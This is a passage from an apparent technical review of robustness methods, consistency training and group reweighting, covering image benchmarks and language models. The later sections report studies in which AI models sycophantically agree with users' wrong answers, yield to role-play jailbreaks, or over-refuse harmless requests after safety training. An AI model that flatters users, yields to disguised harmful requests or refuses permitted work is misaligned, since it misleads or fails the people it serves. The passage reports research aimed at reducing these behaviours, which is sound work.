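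Goel and colleagues derive a guarantee by imagining that every image $x_1$ has a true counterpart $x_2$, such as the same bird on the other background. The square root of the JS divergence obeys the triangle inequality. If $f$ is the classifier and $\tilde x_1$ and $\tilde x_2$ are the generated versions, then

$$\sqrt{\text{JS}(f(x_1);f(x_2))}\le\sqrt{\text{JS}(f(\tilde x_1);f(\tilde x_2))}+\sqrt{\text{JS}(f(x_1);f(\tilde x_1))}+\sqrt{\text{JS}(f(x_2);f(\tilde x_2))}.$$

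Training reduces the first term on the right. The other two depend on how closely the generated images match the real ones. If the first term were zero and each of the other divergences were 0.05 nats, the divergence between the true counterparts could still be as high as 0.2, out of a maximum of 0.69 for two predictions. The full proof bounds the last two terms using a discriminator that takes the original and generated images as a paired input. The main experiments used a standard CycleGAN, which has no such discriminator, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them.

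The table gives worst-group accuracy. The first dataset's two classes are even and odd digits, and most images in one class have a zigzag drawn across them, while most in the other are clean. The CelebA version used here has fewer dark-haired women than usual, which strengthens the link between hair colour and gender.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | CAMEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with zigzags | 71.5% | 93.3% | 97.8% |
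| CelebA, modified | 62.2% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| Waterbirds | 72.7% | 83.8% | 89.1% |
| Skin lesions | 65.6% | 65.0% | 77.5% |

The difference between group DRO and CAMEL on CelebA is within the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, most of CAMEL's gain over group DRO came from landbirds on water, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to 90.4%. Accuracy rose by only 1.5 points for waterbirds on land and fell slightly for both majority groups.

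The size of CAMEL's lead on Waterbirds depends on the baseline. Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4% for a tuned group DRO, which is higher than CAMEL's score. But they cropped each image to the central 77% of its area, which removes some of the background and makes the task easier. Goel and colleagues tested CAMEL on whole images. Running CAMEL on the cropped images would show how much of its 5.3-point lead remains.

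In the skin lesion data, about half the benign images show a coloured bandage and none of the malignant ones do, so group DRO has no malignant images with bandages to upweight. CAMEL generated versions of the benign images with and without bandages, which discourages the network from using a bandage as evidence that a lesion is benign. Accuracy on malignant lesions rose from 65.6% under ERM to 78.9% with CAMEL. When Goel and colleagues pasted bandages onto malignant images, heat maps suggested that the CAMEL network relied on the lesion instead of the bandage.

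However, CAMEL did not rank lesions by risk any better than ERM. With both methods, a random malignant image had a 92.5% chance of getting a higher risk score than a random benign one. Part of the gain on malignant images could therefore come from a shift towards fewer missed cancers and more false alarms, which lowering ERM's decision threshold would also produce.

### Which pairs make the consistency loss useful

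Goel and colleagues also varied the source of the pairs on Waterbirds while keeping the group-robust loss. The table shows worst-group accuracies. "Different birds" means that the consistency loss compared two real images from different groups of the same class. The hand-written augmentations resembled AugMix's, with additions such as colour changes, mixup and blanking out part of the image.

| Pairs | $\lambda=20$ | $\lambda=50$ | $\lambda=200$ |
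|---|---|---|---|
| Different birds | 74.2% | 71.9% | 74.2% |
| Hand-written augmentations | 87.5% | 88.5% | 79.2% |
| CycleGAN | 82.0% | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| CycleGAN and hand-written | 89.1% | 90.6% | 53.5% |

A strong penalty helped only with the CycleGAN pairs. The two images in each pair are meant to differ only in the background, so forcing their predictions to agree removes little useful information. Two different birds differ in many relevant ways, and hand-written augmentations can distort the bird or leave the background unchanged. At $\lambda=200$, the penalty made results worse in both rows with hand-written augmentations.

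If each method uses its best $\lambda$, though, the CycleGAN leads the hand-written augmentations only narrowly, 89.1% to 88.5%, and the table doesn't include the variation between runs. The hand-written augmentations may help mainly by reducing overfitting to the few minority images, since the robust loss already discourages the network from using the background. Their strong result would then be consistent with the earlier argument that rotating an image cannot stop a network from using the background.

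Training on the generated images with ERM raised worst-group accuracy only from 72.7% to 76.9%. At $\lambda=20$, the full method was no better than group DRO without generated images. CAMEL's advantage on Waterbirds therefore seems to require both the images and the strong consistency loss.

### Generators trained on very small groups

The group that most needs extra images also has the fewest images for training a generator. For Waterbirds, the CycleGAN for one class trained on 56 images from each background, and the CycleGAN for the other class trained on 184.

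Such a small sample can miss much of the variation within the group. Suppose a certain species makes up 2% of all waterbirds found on land. A random sample of 56 images has a 32% chance of not containing it, compared with about 2% for a sample of 184. A generator trained without any images of that species on land may make birds of that species resemble those in the sample, because the discriminator scores images higher when they look like those 56. It may also reproduce chance features of the sample, such as a background that happens to appear in most of the images.

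Requiring images to match the originals after translation there and back does not rule out such errors. If a generator darkened every beak when moving a bird to land and lightened it again on the way back, it would meet the requirement. A consistency loss on these pairs would then train the classifier to ignore beak colour, even if it helped to identify the bird. This is the same problem as with the two species that differ only in colour, except that here the generator learned the harmful augmentation instead of a person choosing it.

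Even with 1,000 images per group on CelebA, CycleGAN training was unstable, so Goel and colleagues compared samples from several stages of training by eye to choose the best generator. This can catch obvious flaws but not a subtle change in a feature that matters to the classifier.

The choice of generator also affected the results. On Waterbirds, images from a variant called Augmented CycleGAN lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 72.7% to 63.1%. With the same generator, the full method reached 84.9%, 4.3 points less than with the standard CycleGAN. The robust loss and the consistency loss evidently offset much, but not all, of the drop in accuracy caused by the generator.

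When the spurious feature is easy to isolate, simple editing can avoid a generator's errors, as with the random backgrounds in the ImageNet-9 experiment by Huang and colleagues. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) calls augmentations designed around a particular shift "targeted". Choosing the target takes care, because a background can carry real information. If an animal lives only in forests, pasting it onto random landscapes removes a clue that would still help at a new forest site. Pasting it only onto other forest backgrounds would vary the details of the site while keeping the habitat.

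### LISA

LISA, the selective form of mixup, needs group labels but no generator. Plain mixup pairs images at random, but Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, choose the second image by one of two rules:

- Same label, different background: a waterbird on water with a waterbird on land. The label stays the same while the background becomes a mixture, so the background no longer predicts the label.
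- Same background, different label: a waterbird on land with a landbird on land. The label varies with the proportions of the two birds while the background stays land, so only the birds explain the label.

Yao and colleagues apply each rule half the time for Waterbirds. For CivilComments, where eight identity groups serve as the domains, they use only the first.

These rules also reweight the data. LISA draws the first image at random from the training set and then picks a suitable partner. The first image is usually a landbird on land, and under the second rule its partner must be a waterbird on land. If the two images in a blend count equally on average, waterbirds on land supply about 24% of the blended material, although they make up only 1.2% of the training set. A fair test of LISA must therefore compare it with mixup on balanced data, which Yao and colleagues did. The table gives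 worst-group accuracy.

| Training | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0% | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
| Plain mixup | 3.1% | 56.2% | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| Fixed weights | 66.0% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
| Plain mixup and fixed weights | 71.8% | 85.6% | 88.0% | 66.1% |
| Group DRO | 68.6% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 70.0% |
| LISA | 73.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

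On Waterbirds, LISA scores 33 points higher than plain mixup but only 3.6 points higher than mixup with fixed weights, so its choice of which examples to mix accounts for at most that much of the lead. Fixed weights without any mixup come within 1.2 points of LISA. Weighting also explains nearly all of LISA's lead over plain mixup on the digits and CelebA. On CivilComments, however, weighting slightly lowers mixup's accuracy, and LISA scores 6.5 points higher than mixup with fixed weights.

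The ERM and fixed-weight figures for Waterbirds and CelebA match those Sagawa and colleagues published, so these baselines may not have had the same tuning as LISA. Yao and colleagues also prove that LISA has a lower worst-group error than ERM and plain mixup in a linear model with a strong spurious correlation. The theorem does not cover reweighting, which appears to be the stronger baseline in the experiments.

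LISA also did best on average across five datasets with new domains at test time, such as tissue slides from a new hospital. The gains over ERM were mostly between one and three points. On three of these datasets, LISA worked best when it blended any two images with the same label, regardless of domain. Yao and colleagues suggest that the domains in these three datasets are only weakly linked to the labels, which leaves little spurious correlation to remove.

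The largest gain, from 70.3% to 77.1% on the slides, is about the size of the standard deviation between runs. Plain mixup reached 71.2% in this comparison but 91.8% in the study by Liu, Xu and colleagues, so other differences in training can matter far more than the choice of which examples to mix.

### AdaWAC

CAMEL and LISA need group labels. *Adaptively Weighted Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization for Robust Optimization under Concept Shift* (Dong, Xie and Ward, 2023) introduces AdaWAC, which doesn't need them because it sets a separate weight for each training example. This weight balances the supervised loss on the example's label against a consistency loss.

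AdaWAC trains a network to mark organs in medical scans by classifying every pixel. Many slices of a CT scan contain little or no organ tissue, so the network soon learns to classify nearly all their pixels as background. Ordinary reweighting would then give these slices less weight and make little use of their images. AdaWAC instead uses them to train the network to represent rotated and mirrored scans consistently.

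For slice $i$, let $\ell_i$ be the supervised loss and $a_i$ the consistency loss, a scaled distance between the network's internal representations of two augmented copies. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\max_{\beta\in[0,1]^n}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\beta_i\ell_i+(1-\beta_i)a_i\big].$$

For a fixed network, the maximum is reached by putting all of a slice's weight on whichever loss is larger, so the objective is the average of $\max(\ell_i,a_i)$. The total weight of each slice stays the same, unlike in group DRO.

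The algorithm changes the weights gradually, with the same exponential rule as group DRO. Each $\beta_i$ starts at 0.5. If a nearly empty slice has a supervised loss of 0.1 and a consistency loss of 0.5, its $\beta_i$ falls to 0.40 after one update with a step size of 1, and to 0.12 after five updates with the same losses. If a slice full of organs has a supervised loss of 1.5 and the same consistency loss, its $\beta_i$ rises to 0.73 after one update and 0.99 after five.

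Dong and colleagues tested the parts separately on abdominal CT scans. They scored the results with the Dice coefficient, which measures how much the predicted and true organs overlap and is 100 for a perfect match.

| Training | Dice score |
|---|---|
| ERM | 76.7 ± 0.9 |
| Adaptive weights only | 76.9 ± 0.9 |
| Consistency loss only | 78.0 ± 0.6 |
| Both (AdaWAC) | 79.0 ± 0.2 |

Adaptive weights had almost no effect without a consistency loss to shift weight to. AdaWAC, which combines the two, gained 2.4 points, but this was only 1.0 point more than the consistency loss alone, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. A fixed rule that used labels only for slices containing organs and the consistency loss for the rest scored 77.7. Dong and colleagues suggest that the network benefits from learning the labels of the easy slices early in training, which is possible when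 the weights change gradually.

The gain was larger, from a Dice score of 31.7 to 41.0, when training used only the first half of each scan's slices, most of which contain few organs. This is closer to a test of distribution shift, because the test scans contain a different mixture of slices. However, both scores are far below those from the full training set.

These scans have no spurious feature like the background in Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, AdaWAC would probably shift weight towards the consistency loss for birds on their usual backgrounds, and keep it on the supervised loss for birds on unusual backgrounds and any mislabelled images. Once the network had memorised the birds on unusual backgrounds, their supervised loss would fall and their weight would also shift to the consistency loss. If the only augmentations were rotations and mirroring, that loss would not discourage the network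 from using the background.

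## The two methods in language models

A language model writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. During training, a consistency loss compares the model's responses to two versions of a prompt, and reweighting changes how much each kind of text counts.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

Language models often agree with a user's stated opinion even when that opinion is wrong, a tendency known as sycophancy. If someone writes "I think the answer is B" above an exam question, the right answer stays the same. The question with and without the remark can therefore serve as a pair for a consistency loss.

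Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, proposed a method of this kind, BCT, which has three steps:

1. Give the model the plain question and record its response, including any step-by-step reasoning.
2. Add a cue to the prompt, such as a user's suggestion, that favours a randomly chosen option.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the recorded response to the prompt with the cue.

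The option has to be random because, if the suggestion were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests.

Step 3 looks like ordinary fine-tuning, but it minimises a consistency loss. Let $p_0(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives response $y$ to the plain prompt $x$, and $p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)$ the probability that the trained model gives it to the prompt with the cue, $\tilde x$. If the recorded responses are random samples from $p_0$, the expected loss is

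$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\big]=\text{KL}\big[p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x)\big]+H\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The last term is the entropy of the original responses, which training cannot change. Suppose the original model gives the correct one of two options a probability of 0.9, but only 0.4 after a misleading suggestion. The KL divergence is then 0.55 nats, and training reduces it by raising the 0.4 towards the fixed target of 0.9. In AugMix, lowering the 0.9 could also reduce the JS loss.

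Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 such examples, in which the cue was always a suggested answer, and the same number of ordinary instructions. They trained a control model on its own responses to plain prompts. The table shows how much more often each model chose a particular wrong option when a cue favoured it than without a cue. For the "Are you sure?" and option-order tests, it shows how often the answer changed. The test questions came from datasets not used in training.

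| Cue | Original model | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Prompt contains a wrong answer to the same question | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Black square marks the right answers in the examples, then a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
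| Order of two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average over all eight cues not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

BCT cut the effect of the trained cue by 86% and the average effect of the other eight cues by 37%. The reduction on the other cues was only 20% when training used a single phrasing of the suggestion instead of 64 paraphrases and other variations.

Training hardly changed how much the order of the options affected the model's answers. Option order adds no text that the model could learn to ignore, and no prompt is free of its influence, since options always come in some order. BCT also failed to make answers more consistent across paraphrases of the same question. The entropy of the answers was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as for the control. The model had learned to ignore several kinds of misleading cue, but it was no less sensitive to wording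 in general.

### Matching tokens or matching activations

BCT constrains only the text that the model produces. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared it with a method that constrains the model's internal computation, activation consistency training (ACT). For each token $t$, every layer $l$ of the network passes a vector $h_{t,l}$ to the next layer. ACT minimises the average squared distance between these vectors for the two prompts:

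$$\frac{1}{|T|\,L}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\|h^{\theta}_{t,l}(\tilde x)-h^{0}_{t,l}(x)\big\|^2.$$

Here $h^0$ comes from the original model and stays fixed, and $L$ is the number of layers. The set $T$ contains only the tokens shared by the ends of both prompts, such as the question that follows the user's remark. The cue can affect the activations at these tokens because the network carries information forward from earlier ones. ACT does not use the model's responses.

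Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying activations from the plain prompt into the network while it processed the prompt with the cue. The small model Gemma 2 2B then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they copied activations at just one layer, it did so 65% of the time, which suggests that the cue acts through many layers.

They then trained five Google models and compared BCT and ACT with two baselines. One baseline fine-tuned the models on responses that GPT-3.5-Turbo had written to the plain prompts. The other used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to raise the probability of the model's answer to the plain prompt relative to its answer to the prompt with the cue. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user suggested, on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

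| Model | No training | GPT-3.5 responses | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 73.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

BCT and ACT performed similarly on the Gemma models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most capable of the five models, ACT's gain was within the margin of error, and it lowered accuracy on plain questions from 90.3% to 87.8%. BCT gained 3.2 points and left that accuracy at 89.1%. Training Gemini on responses from the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo reduced it to 66.4%, which is a good reason to train a model on its own responses.

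No method could reach 100% on this test, because a model that ignored the suggestion would still sometimes choose the suggested option by mistake. If Gemini's errors on plain questions were spread evenly over the three wrong options, the maximum would be about 97%. Under that assumption, BCT closed about 30% of the gap to the maximum for Gemini and about 45% for the two 27B Gemma models.

The two methods change the network in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, the distance between the activations for the two prompts grew, while training with ACT barely reduced BCT's loss. A network can evidently produce matching outputs without matching internal computation, as Piratla and Shankar suspected of networks trained with AugMix.

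The difference between BCT and ACT mattered more for jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play. On one test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT reduced the share of successful jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT reduced it only to 52.2%. But BCT also made the model refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. In two sets of only about 100 prompts each, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% and from 89.5% to 77.9%. All the training responses were refusals, so a model that refused everything would have fitted them well. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests with proper answers would help, but they did not test this.

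### When the original answer is wrong

Consistency training teaches the model to repeat the answers it gives to plain prompts, whether or not they are right. If the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.3 on the plain question and 0.8 when the user suggests it, BCT would lower the 0.8 towards 0.3. The sycophancy tests would not detect this harm because they only include wrong suggestions from the user.

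Chua and colleagues did not check the recorded responses against correct answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered only 62.9% of the plain test questions correctly, so many of its training responses were probably wrong. Its accuracy on plain questions was 61.5% after BCT and 61.1% for the control, so training towards consistency did not noticeably reinforce errors on them. BCT more clearly reduced accuracy on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistake, from 52.4% to 45.0%. A model needs to use the user's text in these tasks, just as it needed to use the place names in the dialogue experiment by Huang and colleagues.

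A user's opinion can also be good evidence. If users who volunteer an answer are right 90% of the time and the model is right 60%, the model loses useful information by learning to ignore them. BCT's random suggestions contain no information about the correct answer, so training on them does not teach the model when to trust a user.

Errors are more serious when the recorded response is unsafe, because training could make the model consistently unsafe. For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused in plain form and answered in disguised form, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples. Nobody has to write the responses, but a person or another model still has to judge which ones are acceptable.

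BCT does not need correct answers, which is also an advantage where they are hard to obtain. Chua and colleagues read 971 responses to MMLU questions and looked for reasoning that was internally coherent but supported the wrong answer favoured by the cue. A reviewer who does not know the subject could easily accept such reasoning. It appeared in 27.2% of the original model's responses and 15.1% of responses after BCT.

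### Why a domain's loss is a poor guide

Reweighting enters language-model training when developers choose how much text to take from each domain, such as encyclopaedias, books or computer code. Group DRO, which shifts weight to the groups with the highest loss, seems an obvious way to set these shares. But some text is hard to predict however good the model is. If domain $i$ has the distribution $P_i$, the expected loss of a model $p_\theta$ on it is

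$$\mathbb E_{P_i}\big[-\log p_\theta\big]=H(P_i)+\text{KL}\big[P_i\,\|\,p_\theta\big].$$

Training can reduce only the second term. A list of random serial numbers has high entropy $H(P_i)$, so the loss on it stays high even after the model has learned all there is to learn.

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, subtract the loss of a reference model that has already trained on the same domains. The entropy cancels, and the difference, called the excess loss, is

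$$\text{KL}\big[P_i\,\|\,p_\theta\big]-\text{KL}\big[P_i\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\big].$$

The following invented figures, in nats per token, show the effect.

| Domain | Lowest possible loss | Reference model | Model in training | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers | 3.0 | 3.05 | 3.1 | 0.05 |
| Encyclopaedia articles | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.30 |

If these losses stayed fixed, ten group DRO updates on the raw loss with DoReMi's step size of 1 would give the serial numbers $e^{8}\approx3{,}000$ times as much weight as the articles, although the model can reduce its loss on them by at most 0.1. Ten updates on the excess loss would instead give the articles $e^{2.5}\approx12$ times as much weight as the serial numbers. The reference loss has the same role as the constant that Słowik and Bottou subtract for a group whose images come from bad cameras.

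The correction depends on how good the reference model is. If that model learned a rare domain badly, its loss there is high, so the excess loss is small even though the model being trained could still improve a lot on that domain. The algorithm also sets negative differences to zero for each token, because its updates need non-negative losses. If a model's loss is 0.5 lower than the reference model's on half the tokens and 0.5 higher on the other half, the average excess loss is zero, but the algorithm records 0.25.

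### DoReMi

DoReMi uses group DRO to find domain weights and then discards the robust model. Xie and colleagues first trained a reference model with 280 million parameters. They then trained a second model of the same size with group DRO on its excess loss over the reference model, and averaged the domain weights over that training run. They used those weights to sample text for a model with 8 billion parameters, which they trained in the ordinary way. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation used to train the large one.

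On the Pile, a collection of 22 text domains, the weight of one source of general web text rose from 11.2% to 60.6%, while that of medical papers from PubMed Central fell from 10.7% to 0.5%. The large model nevertheless predicted all 22 domains better than a model trained with the collection's default weights. Its loss on the worst domain was 1.46, compared with 1.71 for the default model. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks was 6.5 points higher, and it reached the default model's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps.

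It is surprising that predictions improve on a domain given less weight, since reweighting usually helps some groups and hurts others. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very random domains both need few examples, and that the model learns patterns from the varied text in between that help on every domain. In a test with smaller models, the gains were not matched by weights based on the raw loss alone or by weights that favoured the domains where the reference model's loss was lowest. This test is more direct evidence for using the excess loss than the main result is.

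The procedure was less reliable with larger helper models. With helpers of 1 billion parameters, the 8-billion-parameter model's loss on its worst domain was 1.58, and most of the extra weight went to a different source of web text. The 1-billion-parameter model trained with group DRO was worse on every domain than one trained normally. Xie and colleagues suspect this is because it trained on reweighted losses, whereas the final model trained on resampled text. On a second collection, with eight domains, the first run gave no clear improvement over equal weights. A second run, which used the first run's weights for its reference model, performed as well as weights tuned directly on the test tasks.

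These experiments mainly test how efficiently a model learns from a mixture of text. The loss on the worst domain is their closest equivalent to worst-group accuracy, but it does not show how the model would perform on a domain missing from the collection.

### Groups of people with different preferences

After pretraining, developers often fine-tune a model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. The groups can then be populations of annotators. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply group DRO to the DPO loss. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, this loss is

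$$\ell=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$.

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer response A and 20% prefer B. Let $p$ be the value of $\sigma$ when A counts as the preferred response. The majority's loss is $-\log p$ and the minority's is $-\log(1-p)$. The ordinary DPO objective is minimised at $p=0.8$, where the majority's loss is 0.22 and the minority's is 1.61. The robust objective is minimised at $p=0.5$, where both groups have a loss of 0.69 and the model favours neither response. This is the same kind of compromise as in Hashimoto and colleagues' example of two groups with opposite values.

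Ramesh and colleagues avoid some of this conflict by adding the group's identity to the prompt. The model can then learn to prefer A for one group and B for the other, and both losses can fall. The weights still matter if one group has less data or preferences that are harder to learn. The algorithm divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data to compensate for unequal group sizes. On a dataset of opinions from around the world, they report that the method significantly improved performance for the worst-performing groups and reduced differences in loss between groups. They acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative and may reduce average performance.

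The reference model in the DPO loss does not correct for difficulty as DoReMi's does. If members of a group agree with each other on only 60% of comparisons, no model can bring the group's average loss below 0.67. With 95% agreement, the minimum is 0.20. Group DRO would therefore give more weight to the divided group, just as it gives more weight to unpredictable text. Subtracting the loss of a model already trained on those judgements might correct this.

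### STaR-DRO and group DRO on a 70-billion-parameter model

In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) tested group DRO on a task where a language model has to produce structured output from messages between patients and clinicians. The model labels the kinds of communication in each message, such as sharing information or taking part in a decision, using nine codes and 38 sub-codes. It also quotes the words that support each label. The training set has only 448 messages, and two of the nine codes account for over 65% of the labels.

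The nine codes serve as groups. Fodeh and colleagues argue that standard group DRO is unstable here because a small batch contains few of the groups and gives noisy estimates of their losses. STaR-DRO makes three main changes:

- It tracks a moving average of each group's loss and compares it with the average for the groups in the current batch.
- It uses a different update rule that can set the weight of an easy group to exactly zero.
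- It converts the group weights $q_g$ into multipliers that never fall below 1.

For $G$ groups, the multiplier is

$$m_g=1+(U-1)\left(\frac{\max(Gq_g-1,\,0)}{G-1}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $U$ is the largest multiplier allowed and $\gamma$ is 0.75. With nine groups and $U=10$, a group that holds a third of the weight gets a multiplier of about 4.2. A group with a ninth of the weight or less keeps a multiplier of 1, even if its weight is zero.

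Because the loss is divided by the sum of the multipliers, giving hard groups larger multipliers also reduces the easy groups' share of the loss. In a batch of three equally long examples with multipliers of 4.2, 1 and 1, each easy example's share falls from 33% to 16%. Fodeh and colleagues' statement that the method emphasises hard groups without suppressing easy ones is therefore only partly true.

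The table compares the F1 scores of ordinary fine-tuning, standard group DRO and STaR-DRO on four Llama models. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the model finds.

| Model size | Codes: fine-tuning | Codes: group DRO | Codes: STaR-DRO | Sub-codes: fine-tuning | Sub-codes: group DRO | Sub-codes: STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 79.2 | 80.0 | 81.5 | 67.8 | 68.7 | 69.3 |
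| 8 billion | 78.6 | 76.9 | 79.8 | 66.5 | 64.3 | 66.8 |
| 3 billion | 78.9 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 64.9 | 63.6 | 66.0 |
| 1 billion | 77.9 | 75.9 | 77.8 | 63.2 | 61.9 | 64.5 |

On the largest model, standard group DRO improved on fine-tuning by 0.8 points for codes and 0.9 for sub-codes, and STaR-DRO added another 1.5 and 0.6. On the three smaller models, standard group DRO did worse than fine-tuning. The paper's own figures show that STaR-DRO slightly lowered the score for codes on the smallest model, from 77.86 to 77.78, despite the paper's claim that it improved both scores at every size. The comparison doesn't include variation between runs, so differences of a point or less are weak evidence. Only the 70-billion-parameter model was trained with its weights compressed to 4 bits, so differences between the models may not be due to size alone.

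These scores cover all the groups together. Fodeh and colleagues measure robustness by each group's validation loss, and on the largest model STaR-DRO's average group loss was 34.4% lower than standard group DRO's. A lower loss does not guarantee better labels. On the 3-billion-parameter model, standard group DRO lowered the average group loss from 0.328 to 0.301, but the score for codes fell by 2.1 points. The loss also includes punctuation and other parts of the output format, so it cannot replace accuracy on the worst group.

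Two earlier problems with reweighting reappear here. Raising the penalty on the parameters from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the loss on all nine groups under STaR-DRO, which is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that group DRO needs strong regularisation. STaR-DRO also has no reference model, so it cannot distinguish ambiguous codes from codes the model has not yet learned. Ambiguity is likely in this task, since the annotators' agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

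### No direct comparison yet

None of these five studies trains the same language model with both methods, so they do not show which works better. The models they trained also lag behind current systems. The newest is the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with step-by-step thinking turned off.

Sycophancy would be a good case for comparing the two methods directly, because a user's opinion is a spurious feature if users in the training data are usually right. Reweighting would give more weight to examples where the user is wrong, which requires knowing the correct answers. Irpan and colleagues describe a related method by Wei and others but did not include it among their baselines. That method fine-tunes a model on synthetic examples where the user's opinion does not predict the truth.

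A fair test would report accuracy separately for questions where the user is right, is wrong, or gives no opinion. The lowest of the three, the worst-group accuracy, would reveal both a model that always agrees with the user and one that has learned to disregard good advice.
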